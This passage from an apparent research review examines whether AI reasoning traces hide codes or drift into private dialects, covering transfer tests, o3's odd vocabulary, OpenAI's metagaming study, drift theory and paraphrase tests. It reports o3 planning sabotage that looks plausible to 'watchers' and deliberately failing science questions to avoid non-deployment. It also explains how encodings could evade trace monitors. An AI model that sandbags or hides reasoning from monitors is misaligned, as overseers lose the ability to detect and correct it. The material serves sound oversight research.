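| Magistral-Small | 62% | 12 | 3 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 2 | 12 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 53% | 8 | 1 |

GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the twelve models but ranked eleventh for first-order transfer. Across all the models and datasets, the correlation between accuracy and first-order transfer was −0.39. The reported 95% interval, −0.42 to −0.36, is very narrow because it comes from resampling the traces. It doesn't account for the choice of models, and a different twelve could give quite a different figure. Kimi-K2 and R1 were both accurate and helpful to readers, so an accurate model can also have high transfer.

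Anyone repeating this comparison should use problems that all the writers solved, as Roytburg and colleagues say they did. Otherwise the more accurate writers would contribute traces for harder problems, and weak readers would do worse on those problems however clear the traces were.

#### Length, leaked answers and other readers

Longer traces transferred better, with a correlation of 0.68. After the researchers removed the part of each score that length could predict, the new ranking still agreed with the original at 0.73 across all three datasets. Within single datasets, the agreement was 0.80 for the logic puzzles but only 0.41 for mathematics and 0.44 for science, and with twelve models the two lower figures could be due to chance. However, adjusting for length may remove part of what the test is meant to measure, because a trace that spells out more steps is bound to be longer.

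Traces typically first stated the answer almost nine tenths of the way through. When the researchers kept only the text before that point, agreement between the new ranking and the original averaged 0.84. Kimi-K2 dropped from first to sixth in mathematics and from second to ninth in science. Much of its apparent helpfulness therefore came from stating answers. OpenReasoning-32B came first on all three datasets, and GPT-OSS-120B stayed near the bottom in mathematics and science.

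Readers did about 33 percentage points worse with traces that ended in a wrong answer, but the writers' ranking stayed roughly the same. If high transfer came only from making the answer easy to copy, the best writers' wrong traces should have been the most misleading.

Changing the reader made little difference to the ranking. Agreement between the two main readers averaged 0.90. On smaller sets of problems, agreement between Phi and much stronger readers, including the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, ranged from 0.74 to 0.93.

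The most relevant check for shared codes used Qwen2.5-14B as the reader, because four of the writers were built on Qwen models. On 151 mathematics problems, replacing Phi with Qwen raised the scores of these four related writers by 33 points and those of the other eight by 24. The related writers rose an average of two places in the ranking in mathematics, one in science and half a place on the logic puzzles. Their advantage of about nine points in mathematics may not come from a shared code, since a model may simply find it easier to continue text in a familiar style. It is also far smaller than the advantage Anwar and colleagues produced with planted codewords.

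#### Why low transfer need not mean a code

A trace can be hard to use because it skips steps. Suppose the model working on the pen problem writes only "4 packs, 36." A capable reader can work out that 40 pens need four packs of 12 and that four packs cost 36 euros. A one-billion-parameter model may be unable to work out either step, although every word in the trace has its ordinary meaning.

This is a plausible explanation for GPT-OSS-120B. Its traces were fairly short and had the least repetition of the twelve models. Training had rewarded right answers, and a strong model can leave out steps it doesn't need. To show that a model was using a code, Roytburg and colleagues would have had to compare a copy of each writer with an equally skilled outside reader, which was not their aim.

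Results from other readers are also evidence against a code, at least for the smaller model in the same family. GPT-OSS-20B ranked ninth of twelve for first-order transfer, yet its traces gave readers the highest average accuracy among the five writers that Pal and colleagues compared. On the medical calculations, they raised the accuracy of OpenThinker-7B, a model from outside the family, from 18% to 44%, whereas OpenThinker's own traces raised it only to 24%. The gain from GPT-OSS-20B's traces is much larger than the standard error of each figure, which is about four or five points with 100 problems. These readers received whole traces without the stated answers, while Roytburg and colleagues averaged over incomplete traces, which lowers the score of a writer whose useful steps come late.

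High transfer also doesn't guarantee that a reader can check a trace. When Roytburg and colleagues had another model insert errors into mathematics traces, Phi's warnings were more reliable for writers with higher transfer (correlation 0.90). For science questions, the relationship did not remain after adjusting for length. Phi was barely better than chance at finding errors in the science traces, probably because it didn't know enough science.

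### From results to a diagnosis

The investigator also needs to know whether the writer uses its trace at all. Liu and colleagues compare the probability *p* that a model gives its answer after its own trace with the probability *q* after a change to the trace:

score = (log *p* − log *q*) / −(log *p* + log *q*)

If removing the trace lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.1, the score is 0.91, so the model depends heavily on the trace. If removing it makes no difference, the score is 0. A second version replaces the trace with irrelevant reasoning of the same length. If the model does badly without a trace but well with irrelevant text, it is using the tokens for extra computation rather than for their meaning.

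Liu and colleagues tested these measures on versions of one model that they had trained to behave in known ways, and the scores mostly moved as expected. They warn that deleting or replacing a trace also puts a model in an unfamiliar situation, which can inflate the scores and make the trace look more important than it is. They chose tasks on which a small model scored below 20% without a trace and above 90% with one. Tasks like these are a good choice for any decoding test because they leave room for a trace to improve the score.

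| Who can read the trace | Likely diagnosis | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Ordinary reasoning, at least for this question | Cut the trace before the answer and ask a different question |
| Only copies and relatives | A shared code, which may be a harmless dialect | Try stronger outsiders with more time, then fine-tune one |
| Of the outsiders, only the fine-tuned one | A convention that readers can learn from examples | Make sure the training didn't just improve its problem-solving |
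| Nobody, yet the writer needs it | Tokens that give room to calculate, a code that needs a key, or a poorly chosen question | Give the writer irrelevant text of the same length |
| Nobody, and removal costs nothing | A leftover of training, or reasoning written after the model had settled on its answer | Repeat the test on harder problems |

In the fourth row, "nobody" means that no reader, including the copy, can answer questions about what the trace contains. A copy that can't answer them should still reach the writer's answer if it replays the whole trace, because it is then doing exactly what the writer did. If the fine-tuned outsider can answer the questions and the copy can't, the copy may be withholding what it understands, or the investigator may have quoted the trace to it instead of having it replay the trace.

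The trace is still worth reading when the result matches the last row, because a model that can solve a problem without its trace can still mention there that it plans to mislead the user.

### An invented test on 200 problems

The figures in this example are invented. An investigator suspects that a model's odd wording carries meaning, and chooses 200 problems that the model rarely solves without a trace. The investigator cuts each trace just before the answer first appears. Every reader receives the shortened trace in place of its own reasoning and must answer immediately. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with standard errors in brackets.

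| Reader | No trace | Shuffled trace | Plain trace from a third model | Writer's trace | Gain from writer's trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 20 (2.8) | 31 (3.3) | 78 (2.9) | 80 (2.8) | 60 (3.7) |
| Relative | 21 (2.9) | 30 (3.2) | 76 (3.0) | 66 (3.3) | 45 (3.9) |
| Outsider of equal skill | 20 (2.8) | 27 (3.1) | 77 (3.0) | 36 (3.4) | 16 (3.3) |
| Weaker model | 8 (1.9) | 11 (2.2) | 42 (3.5) | 15 (2.5) | 7 (2.3) |
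| Fine-tuned outsider | 22 (2.9) | 29 (3.2) | 75 (3.1) | 62 (3.4) | 40 (3.9) |

The standard error of an accuracy *a* on *n* problems is √(*a*(1 − *a*)/*n*). The gain needs a different formula because each reader attempts the same problems twice. If a reader gets a share *b* of the problems right only with the trace and a share *c* right only without it, the standard error of the gain is √((*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²)/*n*). The copy got 124 problems right only with the trace and 4 only without it, so *b* is 0.62, *c* is 0.02 and the standard error is 3.7 points.

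The copy gained 44 points more than the outsider of equal skill. If the two gains are treated as independent, the standard error of this difference is about 5 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. A general lack of skill doesn't explain it either, because the outsider did almost as well as the copy with plain traces. The shuffled traces helped every reader a little, which suggests that readers could get some of the answers from stray numbers.

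Fine-tuning raised the outsider's gain from 16 to 40 points but raised its score without a trace by only 2, so the outsider learned much more about reading the traces than about solving the problems. The relative's result suggests that part of the convention formed before the writer's final training. The writer's wording therefore carries meaning that related models can read and an outsider can learn to read, which fits the third row of the table of diagnoses. The figures don't show whether the writer was trying to hide anything.

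Skipped steps could still explain the result, since the copy and the fine-tuned outsider may both have learned which steps the writer tends to leave out. To check, the investigator could give the traces to a much stronger outsider. A large gain would suggest that skipped steps are the more likely explanation, while a small gain from these traces but a large one from plain traces would suggest unfamiliar conventions.

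Five traces for each of 200 problems would provide less evidence than 1,000 independent problems, because traces for the same problem tend to succeed or fail together. A test of this size is also too small to detect subtle effects. A nine-point advantage like the one for Qwen's relatives would be less than two standard errors from zero, and the test would need about 550 problems for that advantage to reach three standard errors.

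## Reading one model's dialect: the model itself and trained people

Outsiders can't run a full decoding test on OpenAI's o3, the model with the best-known dialect, because OpenAI doesn't release its weights and usually doesn't release its raw traces. They have had to work from published excerpts and the model's answers to questions about its words. A few people with better access have read a great many of its traces.

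### The vocabulary of o3

Bronson Schoen and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, published many of these excerpts in a 2025 paper on training models not to scheme. Certain words recur in the excerpts, including "disclaim", "overshadow", "marinade", "vantage", "illusions" and "parted". One o3 trace on a chemistry question contains the line "Use vantage illusions parted parted vantage Myself overshadow." In the worst passages, the model repeats a few of these words many times before it returns to the problem.

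Schoen and colleagues compared word frequencies in the traces with those in ordinary web text. In some tests, "overshadow" was up to 60,000 times as common in the traces. If a word appeared once in ten million words of web text, that ratio would mean about one use in every 170 words of reasoning. But a single long loop can repeat the word dozens of times, so the ratio doesn't show how many traces contain it.

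1a3orn had guessed that the published examples were about the strangest one in a thousand. After another commenter pointed to these frequencies, 1a3orn agreed that the words are very common but noted that outsiders see only the traces somebody chose to publish.

Some of o3's uses of "overshadow" make sense in context. In "This overshadows user instruction because developer-level instructions outrank user instructions", a reader can replace "overshadows" with "overrides" without losing any meaning. The meaning is much harder to guess when o3 uses the word as a noun, as in "They may test overshadow".

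A LessWrong user called faul_sname searched the published traces from one test, in which the model has a reason to fail questions on purpose, and found "marinade" 114 times. In 100 of those cases, it ended the same string, "they parted disclaim marinade". This counts against the idea that the words are interchangeable padding, since padding should turn up in many different orders. But it also makes "marinade" less like a word, because a word that nearly always appears in one string can't add much meaning of its own.

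1a3orn suggests a statistical check on whether the strange words form a working language. Word frequencies in human languages roughly follow the Zipf-Mandelbrot law, which says that the frequency of the *r*-th most common word is proportional to 1/(*r* + *b*)^*a*, where *a* and *b* are constants. If the model had a working language of its own, that language would probably follow the law too. But random typing can produce a similar curve, so only a bad fit would be informative.

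GPT-5, a later OpenAI model, also writes "marinade", "illusions" and "overshadow", and several commenters suspect that OpenAI built GPT-5 by training o3 further or by training a new model on o3's traces. Schoen reports that gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open model, does not use these words. If it did, outsiders could replay its traces with the suspect words deleted.

### Asking the model what its words mean

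nostalgebraist gave o3 the phrase "marinade parted illusions overshadow vantage purposely Myself disclaim" and asked it to think until it had worked the phrase out. In the published excerpt, the model treated the phrase as a puzzle written by someone else. It turned the length of each word into a letter of the alphabet and looked for an acronym made from synonyms. While considering whether the phrase was nonsense, it started to produce the phrase itself, but it never remarked that this was what it was trying to explain. It wrote the same 14 words 14 times in a row, added "(lol)", wrote that it should stop and then tried shifting the words' first letters along the alphabet. Similar loops followed later in the trace.

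METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found the word "marinade" many times in GPT-5's reasoning traces and could not determine what it meant. In one example, GPT-5 writes that it must "ensure marinade" and then names the model its code has to call. A LessWrong user told GPT-5 that it often used the word in its reasoning and asked what it meant. GPT-5 replied that "marinade" was its shorthand for a hard requirement that must be built into the solution.

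That answer fits the example, but any reader can already tell from "must ensure" that a requirement is coming. When another user asked similar questions several times, GPT-5 sometimes answered "must keep", sometimes "let this soak in" and sometimes something unrelated, and the user concluded that it was guessing. Nobody in the discussion put the same question to a model from another company. If such a model had given the same explanations, GPT-5's answers would have shown no special knowledge of its own word.

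A third attempt tested how the words affect o3 instead of asking what they mean. faul_sname inserted some of o3's odd words, such as "marinade disclaim illusions", into a request for a new kind of sudoku, and o3 ignored them. When faul_sname inserted "glitch quantum glitch syntax" instead, o3 commented on the phrase, and the random words influenced the result. faul_sname thought the odd words might act on o3 as a nudge in some simple direction rather than as language.

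Another user then ran the "glitch" prompt again, and this time o3 mentioned only using fewer given digits "for a more glitchy feel". The same user tried near-synonyms of the odd words, beginning with "renounce sauce renounce visions", and o3 wrongly reported a request to renounce "references". A glitch theme is also more natural for a sudoku than a "disclaim" theme, which could explain why o3 took up only the first. Users normally see only a summary of o3's trace, so the full trace may have included discussion of the odd words that the summary left out.

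All of these tests are very small. The sudoku comparison seems to rest on one published run of each prompt, and the repeat on a handful of runs. nostalgebraist describes the wider evidence as hard to summarise. None of the tests had an answer key, so even a confident explanation from the model couldn't have been scored.

Schoen's objection is more basic. OpenAI's models reason in one channel and receive the user's messages in another, and Schoen sees no principled reason to conclude that a model can't use words in its reasoning just because it fails to explain them in a prompt. The objection is sound, within limits, because quoting a word doesn't return the network to the state it was in when it wrote that word, whereas a replay would. But nostalgebraist points out that the loops appeared in the reasoning itself, right next to the attempt to analyse the phrase, so the separate channels can't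 fully explain why the model missed the connection.

But that shows only that the model failed to comment on the words. To test whether it could use them, someone with access could replay a trace up to an odd word and compare what the model does next with and without that word. One user proposed an easier test, which is to give the model text ending in "we also must ensure marinade, meaning" and have it complete the sentence.

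The two sides agree more than they appear to. Schoen is almost certain that long identical repetitions serve no function and that some other uses of the same words do. Likewise, nostalgebraist thinks deleting the words everywhere would probably harm the model. They disagree mainly about the cases in between.

### Reviewers who learned to read o3

In March 2026, OpenAI published a study by Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya of "metagaming", which they define as reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the story of the task. In one of their tests, an AI safety board asks the model for a copy of survey answers it has already given in private. The model is metagaming if it reasons about whether a hidden program will compare the two sets of answers. The study examines a series of checkpoints (saved versions of the model) from part of o3's reinforcement learning, before any safety training.

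The reviewers found that o3 used several ordinary words, such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator", for whatever was checking or scoring it. The model rarely used these words early in this training. Later it used them more often, and a growing share of the uses referred to something outside the scenario. A glossary made from one checkpoint could therefore mislead someone reading traces from another.

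Finding these terms took extensive manual review. Comparing word frequencies with web text works well for "overshadow", because hardly anybody writes it so often, but badly for a common word used in a new sense. In an invented example, a model fixing a sports app writes "the scoreboard may check the timestamps", which could refer to the app or to the program that will grade the repair. A search for rare words would not flag this sentence. So some of the words a safety monitor most needs to understand look normal, and the words easiest to find in o3's traces include many that probably do nothing in the loops.

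"Watchers" is the easiest of the three for an outsider to understand. In an example that 1a3orn quotes, o3 wants its sabotage to look plausible to "watchers" who might run tests, and most readers will understand this immediately. One commenter thought the word sounded religious, while another took it to mean people who might read the trace. 1a3orn argued that this kind of jargon falls far short of a new language and that bored nine-year-olds could invent it. Schoen replied that the claim was only that meanings drift, not that there was a new language, and that a reader can still lose track of those meanings.

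Other words don't refer to any single thing. METR had noticed that GPT-5 sometimes attributes a test to Redwood Research, a real AI safety organisation. OpenAI found that o3 used "Redwood" for almost anything to do with AI safety or evaluation, and used it more often than "OpenAI" across the five tests in the study. It sometimes applied the name to similar tasks that it seemed to remember and may have made up. The model also mixed up "reward", "grade" and "score", and confused "training" with "evaluation". By the end of this training, the reviewers had trouble answering seemingly simple questions, such as whether the model thought it was in an alignment test.

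Even practised readers disagree about "Myself", which o3 writes with a capital letter in the middle of sentences. Schoen has the impression that it fairly consistently means the voice that does the reasoning, as opposed to ChatGPT, which gives the answer. nostalgebraist at first had the same idea but came to doubt it, because many uses seemed interchangeable with "I" or "we". One published trace gives some support to both views. It contains "Myself (analysis channel) is internal", as Schoen's reading predicts, but shortly afterwards it contains "Myself as ChatGPT", which doesn't fit that reading.

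Even after learning the vocabulary, the reviewers could not tell why the model acted as it did. In one test, the model discovers that a high score on science questions will stop its developers from deploying it. In one trace it wonders how anyone could tell a cunning model that fails on purpose from an incompetent one, and decides to fail to "demonstrate cunning". The researchers changed parts of the scenario to test whether this reasoning caused the behaviour, but the results for this version of o3 were unclear. In the discussion of the study's LessWrong post, *Metagaming matters for training evaluation and oversight*, one author wrote that the traces were often compatible with many mutually exclusive stories, and that turning one into a single coherent account felt "a bit like reading tea leaves".

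The study is the best evidence so far that a person can learn part of a model's dialect. It falls short of a decoding test because the same people worked out the meanings and judged whether they fitted. A stricter study would have reviewers write a glossary from one set of traces, then measure how well new readers can use it to predict the model's next step in traces nobody has interpreted.

### Human shorthand in DeepSeek V3.2

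A dialect can also come from people. 1a3orn gave DeepSeek V3.2, an open model, logic puzzles about the order of events named after animals. The traces began in nearly complete sentences and became terser. The model dropped "is" and "are", left out spaces after commas and occasionally switched to Chinese. DeepSeek had penalised long traces during training and rewarded the model for keeping to one language, so a reader might take these changes for the start of a private language that fits more meaning into fewer tokens.

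The token counts do not support that. In one trace the model gave each animal a short name:

| Full name | Tokens | Short name | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | Dg | 2 |
| Fish | 1 | Fs | 2 |
| Cat | 1 | Ct | 1 |
| Bird | 1 | Bd | 1 |

None of these abbreviations saves a token, and two use an extra one. A later passage with the short names took 92 tokens, while 1a3orn's version with the full names took 89. Abbreviating "Dog" does save effort for a person writing by hand, so the model was probably imitating the notes people make when they work through a problem quickly. Such notes would have been in its training data.

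The Chinese text supports the same conclusion. It usually made sense in context, such as the words for "at least" in the middle of an English sentence. In one trace that faul_sname noticed, the model wrote 也不知到 instead of the correct 也不知道, roughly "don't know either". The characters 到 and 道 are both pronounced *dào*. Many people type Chinese by spelling out the sound and picking a character from a list, so they can easily choose the wrong one. A language model doesn't type this way, so it must have learned the mistake from text that people typed.

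This is good evidence that the shorthand in these traces came from human writing. It is limited evidence about o3, whose "scoreboard" resembles neither an abbreviation nor a typing error, and the puzzles were simple and all of one type. The token count also doesn't rule out drift, since a word whose meaning has shifted need not be shorter than the word it replaced. 1a3orn accepts that such drift is a separate possibility that the argument about tokens didn't address, but thinks it unlikely.

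A dialect's origin affects how easily people can read it. Someone who has taken hurried notes in both languages could follow most of the DeepSeek text without training, but even a fluent English reader has to learn from examples what "aggregator" refers to in o3's text.

### How well people read ordinary traces

People can also misread traces that contain no dialect, and an investigator needs to know how often this happens before blaming odd words for a human reader's mistakes. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (*Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, 2025) tested whether people can tell which sentences in a trace affect later ones. The traces came from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B working on 15 grade-school mathematics problems that both models solved.

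To test whether a sentence in a trace depended on an earlier one, the researchers removed the earlier sentence and had the model write the later one again with all randomness turned off. If an AI judge found that the meaning had changed, they counted the later sentence as dependent on the removed one. They then gave 80 people the same 50 questions, with extra pay for high scores. Each question showed a trace and asked which one of four marked sentences would change a later target sentence if removed. Participants also saw how the new version of the target would begin.

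| Measure | Correct |
|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 25% |
| All participants, on average | 29.0% |
| Worst and best participant | 12% and 48% |
| On DeepSeek-R1's traces | 37.8% |
| On Qwen3-32B's traces | 20.9% |
| Most popular answer to each question | 40% |

Participants did no better when they took longer over a question, had a technical education or were familiar with reasoning traces. On half of the questions, at least 50% of the participants agreed on an answer, but that answer was right on only 10 of the 25 (40%), which isn't clearly better than chance.

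One question shows why the task is so hard. A man runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct answer is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," though a sensible reader would pick the earlier sentence that mentions 60 metres. When the researchers removed the "Hmm" sentence, the model planned its approach instead of listing the facts. Removing the sentence with the number made no real difference, presumably because the model could still read the number in the question.

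So these readers had understood the trace in the ordinary sense, and could surely have said how long each sprint was. Levy and colleagues tested a harder skill, predicting the effect of removing a sentence. A fact that appears twice will look unimportant on that test even if the model relies on it. The result is a serious warning for anyone who reads a trace to find out what caused an answer, but it provides much less evidence about whether people can find a plan or an intention that the text states openly.

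Bhambri and colleagues, whose participants found raw DeepSeek-R1 traces harder to understand than summaries of them, also measured effort. The questions concerned which events in a short text happened at the same time, and each person rated five examples. The raw traces scored 4.65 out of 5 for mental demand and 4.58 for frustration, compared with 2.31 and 2.42 for short, correct traces generated by a program. (The paper calls these figures medians, but they are probably means.) R1's traces were demanding because they were long, not because they used strange words. Participants rated the program's traces as the easiest to follow, yet these were among the worst for training smaller models.

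But ratings like those can be misleading. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, had 50 people judge explanations that GPT-5 wrote in six formats, such as a plain chain of steps, a plan followed by its execution, or a list of smaller problems. They kept only the 27 of 140 candidate problems on which all six versions reached the right answer, so that no format could look better just because its answer was correct. They planted a single error in each of 42 explanations and asked people to find it.

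The participants preferred the formats with plans and smaller problems, but they were better at finding errors in the plain chain of steps. With the preferred formats, they also more often marked correct explanations as wrong, and they expressed high trust and little willingness to check. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) similarly reports that people who trusted and agreed with a model's reasoning more found fewer of its mistakes.

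Planting errors is the closest of these methods to a decoding test, because the researchers already know what readers should find. None of these four studies taught people a model's dialect first, so the closest human counterpart to the fine-tuned outside model is still the small group who reviewed o3's traces for OpenAI.

### Whether drift is the default

If o3's dialect was an accident, better training could avoid it, and reviewers might never need to learn another. But if reinforcement learning normally produces such dialects, reviewers will have to keep learning new ones, perhaps with each checkpoint.

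Schoen thinks a model trained only on whether its answers are right will drift away from ordinary meanings unless its developer acts to prevent it. He doesn't claim that it will invent a new language or fall into loops, and he thinks there are probably countermeasures that take few resources. In nostalgebraist's view, the legibility of a trace at models' present level of ability depends on messy details, such as how the model wrote when reinforcement learning began, and isn't determined by the pressure to solve problems. 1a3orn largely agrees, and adds that developers shape the style heavily by training on example traces before reinforcement learning.

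#### A proof that drift is possible

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, approach the question mathematically. Let *P*(*z*, *y* | *x*) be the probability that a person given the problem *x* would write the trace *z* and the answer *y*, and let π(*z*, *y* | *x*) be the probability that the model would. They define language drift as the average over problems of

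Σ *P*(*z*, *y* | *x*) ln [*P*(*z*, *y* | *x*) / π(*z*, *y* | *x*)],

where the sum runs over all possible traces and answers. This quantity, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is 0 if the model writes exactly as people do, and it becomes large when the model almost never writes things that people often write.

Their first theorem is that training on answers alone sets no upper limit on drift, because the reward doesn't depend on the trace. Their second is that supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate fixed example traces, does limit drift, because moving too far from human writing would also mean moving away from the examples. These results show how much drift each kind of training permits, but not how much will occur in a real training run.

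The third theorem sounds more alarming because, for any limit on drift, a model that drifts further could earn a higher reward. Sullivan and Koller conclude that developers can't constrain drift without limiting performance. However, their definition of drift covers the answer as well as the trace, and an invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose a certain kind of problem has only one possible wrong answer, and people answer correctly 90% of the time whatever trace they have written. A model writes exactly the same traces as people but makes fewer mistakes.

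| The model's error rate | Reward | Drift by this definition |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| 0.1% | 0.999 | 0.37 |
| One in a million | 0.999999 | 1.06 |

Drift keeps growing as the error rate approaches zero, even though the traces stay the same. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that drift can come entirely from the answers, but argue that it still counts. They reason that on a problem most people can't solve, a typical human trace is wrong, so a model that follows such a trace with the right answer must be using its words in some other sense. But the model could also write a correct trace in clear English, as an unusually good mathematician would. Their definition would count that as drift too, although a monitor could easily read the trace. They also say that they have not established how much drift a practically useful reward requires.

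Their experiments are more relevant to the dispute. They report more drift under reinforcement learning than under imitation when the model didn't already know how to do the task. In one trace, a small Llama model confused the cost of grooming a dog with the cost of the dog. Models trained separately from the same starting model on the same problems also developed different habits. These results support Schoen's claim that drift happens. They also support nostalgebraist on which words result, since the vocabulary seems to depend on the training run. Sullivan and Koller suggest that models trained on the same tasks might therefore be unable to monitor one another, but different wording alone doesn't establish that.

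#### Evidence from large models

Schoen's best evidence is that meanings shifted in o3 before its safety training. He also points to R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning without first showing it human examples. DeepSeek reported that R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and mixed languages. For R1, it added a reward for staying in one language, which slightly reduced performance. In the discussion below 1a3orn's typology, Schoen cites a Meta report on a coding model. According to the report, gibberish usually becomes rarer early in training but can increase later, once a few successful attempts happen to contain some.

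Each of these examples has a weakness. Sullivan and Koller note that mixing languages may not count as drift, because bilingual people do it too. Jose's survey seemed to show that illegible traces were widespread, but it became much weaker evidence when nostalgebraist reran R1 on another host. 1a3orn objects to counting o3, GPT-5 and later OpenAI models as separate cases, because a developer that trains each model on the previous one's traces could pass a single accident from model to model.

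As far as nostalgebraist and 1a3orn have seen, models from many other companies also write much more readable traces than o3, including some models that are more capable or have probably had more reinforcement learning. If o3's style were the default, nostalgebraist would expect some other developer to have ended up with it by following a simple recipe without caring much about legibility.

Schoen answers that those developers may have trained their models, on purpose or by accident, to produce readable traces. Anthropic, which the participants discuss at length, trained directly on traces until Claude 4.5, taught later models to imitate traces from earlier ones, and accidentally exposed some traces from several recent models to the system that assigned rewards. This history could explain why Claude's reasoning read so much like ordinary prose. But nostalgebraist complains that no trace could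 count against the argument, because a strange trace is taken as support and a clear one as a sign that somebody must have intervened.

The loops in o3 complicate both positions. Schoen was surprised to find that repetitions such as "disclaim disclaim illusions" were far rarer in traces from before safety training than in traces from after it. The safety training included supervised fine-tuning on traces, so it seems to have produced most of the text that many people had blamed on reinforcement learning. The most bizarre passages therefore no longer support the case for drift by default, but the changed meanings of words like "scoreboard" still do.

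It also weakens his explanation for other companies' readable traces. If deliberate training on o3's traces made them less legible, nostalgebraist argues, nobody can assume that accidental exposure made Claude's more legible. Still, the two interventions were quite different, and one surprising result doesn't show what the other would do. He finds even the o3 traces from before safety training harder to read than those of any other model he has worked with.

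Evidence published after most of this exchange somewhat favours Schoen. During the exchange, nostalgebraist wrote that he would be surprised if Claude ever became as illegible as o3. Anthropic has since described the card puzzle on which Claude Mythos 5's traces became incomprehensible, which makes it harder to treat strange traces as one company's mistake. However, those traces look more like extreme shorthand than like "vantage illusions parted".

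The evidence therefore fits a moderate version of Schoen's claim, in which training on answers alone often loosens a model's wording, especially on long or unfamiliar tasks, and the model's starting point and later training determine how much the wording loosens and which words change. A firmer conclusion would require developers to publish what they did to their models' traces at each stage, or someone to train a large open model on new tasks with no pressure on its traces and keep every checkpoint.

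## Translating a trace and testing whether anything is lost

Reviewers who can't keep up with a model's changing vocabulary could have another model translate each trace into plain English. This worked well for QwQ's Chinese passages, and anyone who reads Chinese can check the translation against the original. Nobody can check a translation of "vantage illusions parted" that way, and a language model will probably return fluent English for it whether or not the phrase means anything.

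In the earlier trace "Heron, heron, finch, so 15:45", a heron stands for 45 minutes and a finch for 5. A translator that knows the code would write "Two lots of 45 minutes and one of 5 make 95, so the train arrives at 15:45." A translator that doesn't know the code but can see the question might write "Adding 95 minutes to 14:10 gives 15:45." Both versions are clear and correct, but the second contains only the translator's own arithmetic and would have been the same if the birds had meant nothing.

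### Telling a translation from a story

A better check is to test how well readers solve problems using the plain version. If the translation has kept the content, the model that wrote the trace should do as well with it as with the original, and outsiders should do better. In the invented test on 200 problems, a copy of the writer got 80% right with the original traces, and an outsider of equal skill got 36%. The results below show how the same two readers did with translations from three invented translators.

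| Text | Copy | Outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Original traces | 80% | 36% |
| Translator A's version | 79% | 74% |
| Translator B's version | 41% | 40% |
| Translator C's version | 96% | 95% |

Translator A passes. Translator B replaced the odd passages with plausible remarks, so the copy lost what it had been using. Translator C probably solved the problems itself and wrote up its own solutions, because translation alone shouldn't make the copy 16 points better.

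C would be harder to catch if it were only about as good at the problems as the writer. Withholding the question from the translator helps a little, though many traces restate it. Testing on traces that lead to wrong answers helps more. If the trace about the pens wrongly arrives at three packs and 27 euros, a faithful translation should lead readers to 27 euros, whereas a translator doing its own arithmetic will tend to arrive at 36. Shuffling a trace's odd words before translation is another useful control, as in a decoding test.

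A translation can also preserve every calculation but omit the model's remark that it thinks it is being tested. To check for this, the investigator needs to plant some such remarks in the original trace and ask readers of the translation about them.

If only a copy of the model that wrote the trace can produce a translation that passes the test, the content is recoverable, but reviewers depend on the model they are trying to check. A translation by an outsider is much better for monitoring, because the developer can choose an outsider it trusts.

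### Training students on paraphrases

A paraphrase test rewrites a trace in other words to check whether the text becomes less useful, rather than to make it clearer. It is meant to catch information in features that a person would normally ignore. For instance, Anthropic describes a model that records one bit by choosing a bulleted or a numbered list, then uses that bit later in the trace.

The obvious method is to rewrite each paragraph as the model produces it and have the model continue from the new wording. Fabien Roger, a researcher at Anthropic, briefly tried this in 2025 and found that it seemed to distract the model. Asking the model to divide its reasoning into marked blocks, without any rewriting, lowered its accuracy on mathematics by 7%.

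Roger's main test therefore trained new models, or students, on finished traces.

1. Roger collected 10,000 traces from an early checkpoint of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all from mathematics problems that it had answered correctly.
2. An older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rewrote them. Its instructions standardised the phrasing, to remove small choices of wording, and it picked its words with some randomness, so that any remaining choices would be less likely to follow the original's.
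3. Roger trained one student on the original traces and another on the paraphrases. Both started from the base model of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had not been through the reinforcement learning that might have created a code.
4. Both students then answered 1,500 questions from MATH, a set of competition problems, writing out their own reasoning first.

If the writer had kept useful information in its exact wording, the first student could have learned to use it and the second could not have. The second student should then have scored lower, but the two scores were very close.

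Roger also estimated how much a code could have contributed. The rewriting had visibly changed the text, so Roger assumed it had broken at least a fifth of any link between wording and hidden content. A code would then have contributed at most five times the gap between the students, or about 7 percentage points, whereas having a trace at all raised scores by more than 50. This implies a gap of about 1.4 points between the students, and each score had a standard error of about one point. By the same arithmetic, a 5-point gap could mean that a code contributed 25 points, and Roger said a 5-point gap in a new model would be very concerning.

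The estimate is rough because the figure of a fifth is a judgment from looking at the paraphrases, and the multiplication assumes that a code loses value in proportion to the damage. Roger also acknowledged that a small amount of readable reasoning might account for most of the 50 points.

Students trained with an empty trace did poorly, and so did students trained to count from 1 to 3,000 before answering. The problems therefore required reasoning, and extra tokens alone were not enough. Smaller base models made much weaker students, but again, whether they were trained on original or paraphrased traces made little difference.

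Deleting words at random was less informative, because students have trouble imitating damaged text of any kind. Removing 5% of the words lowered accuracy slightly and removing 20% lowered it a lot, with no significant difference between originals and paraphrases. If the originals had contained a fragile code, accuracy should have dropped more for them than for the paraphrases.

The paraphrases also changed more than the wording. In one trace, the model correctly works out that the cosecant of 330 degrees is −2, then writes "Actually, hang on" and rechecks the calculation. The paraphrase replaces this hesitation with "This is wrong". In the published examples, students trained on such text also call correct results wrong and start again. Accuracy hardly fell despite this, which is reassuring, but the changes show how difficult it is to alter only the wording of a trace.

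### The test on Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic repeated the test for Claude Opus 4.6, which it released in February 2026. The researchers took 11,000 mathematics transcripts from the model's reinforcement learning and had Claude Sonnet 4 rewrite the traces, using new instructions that made it copy long passages less often. They cut the text after each trace down to the final answer, which stopped the students from learning the original wording from that text.

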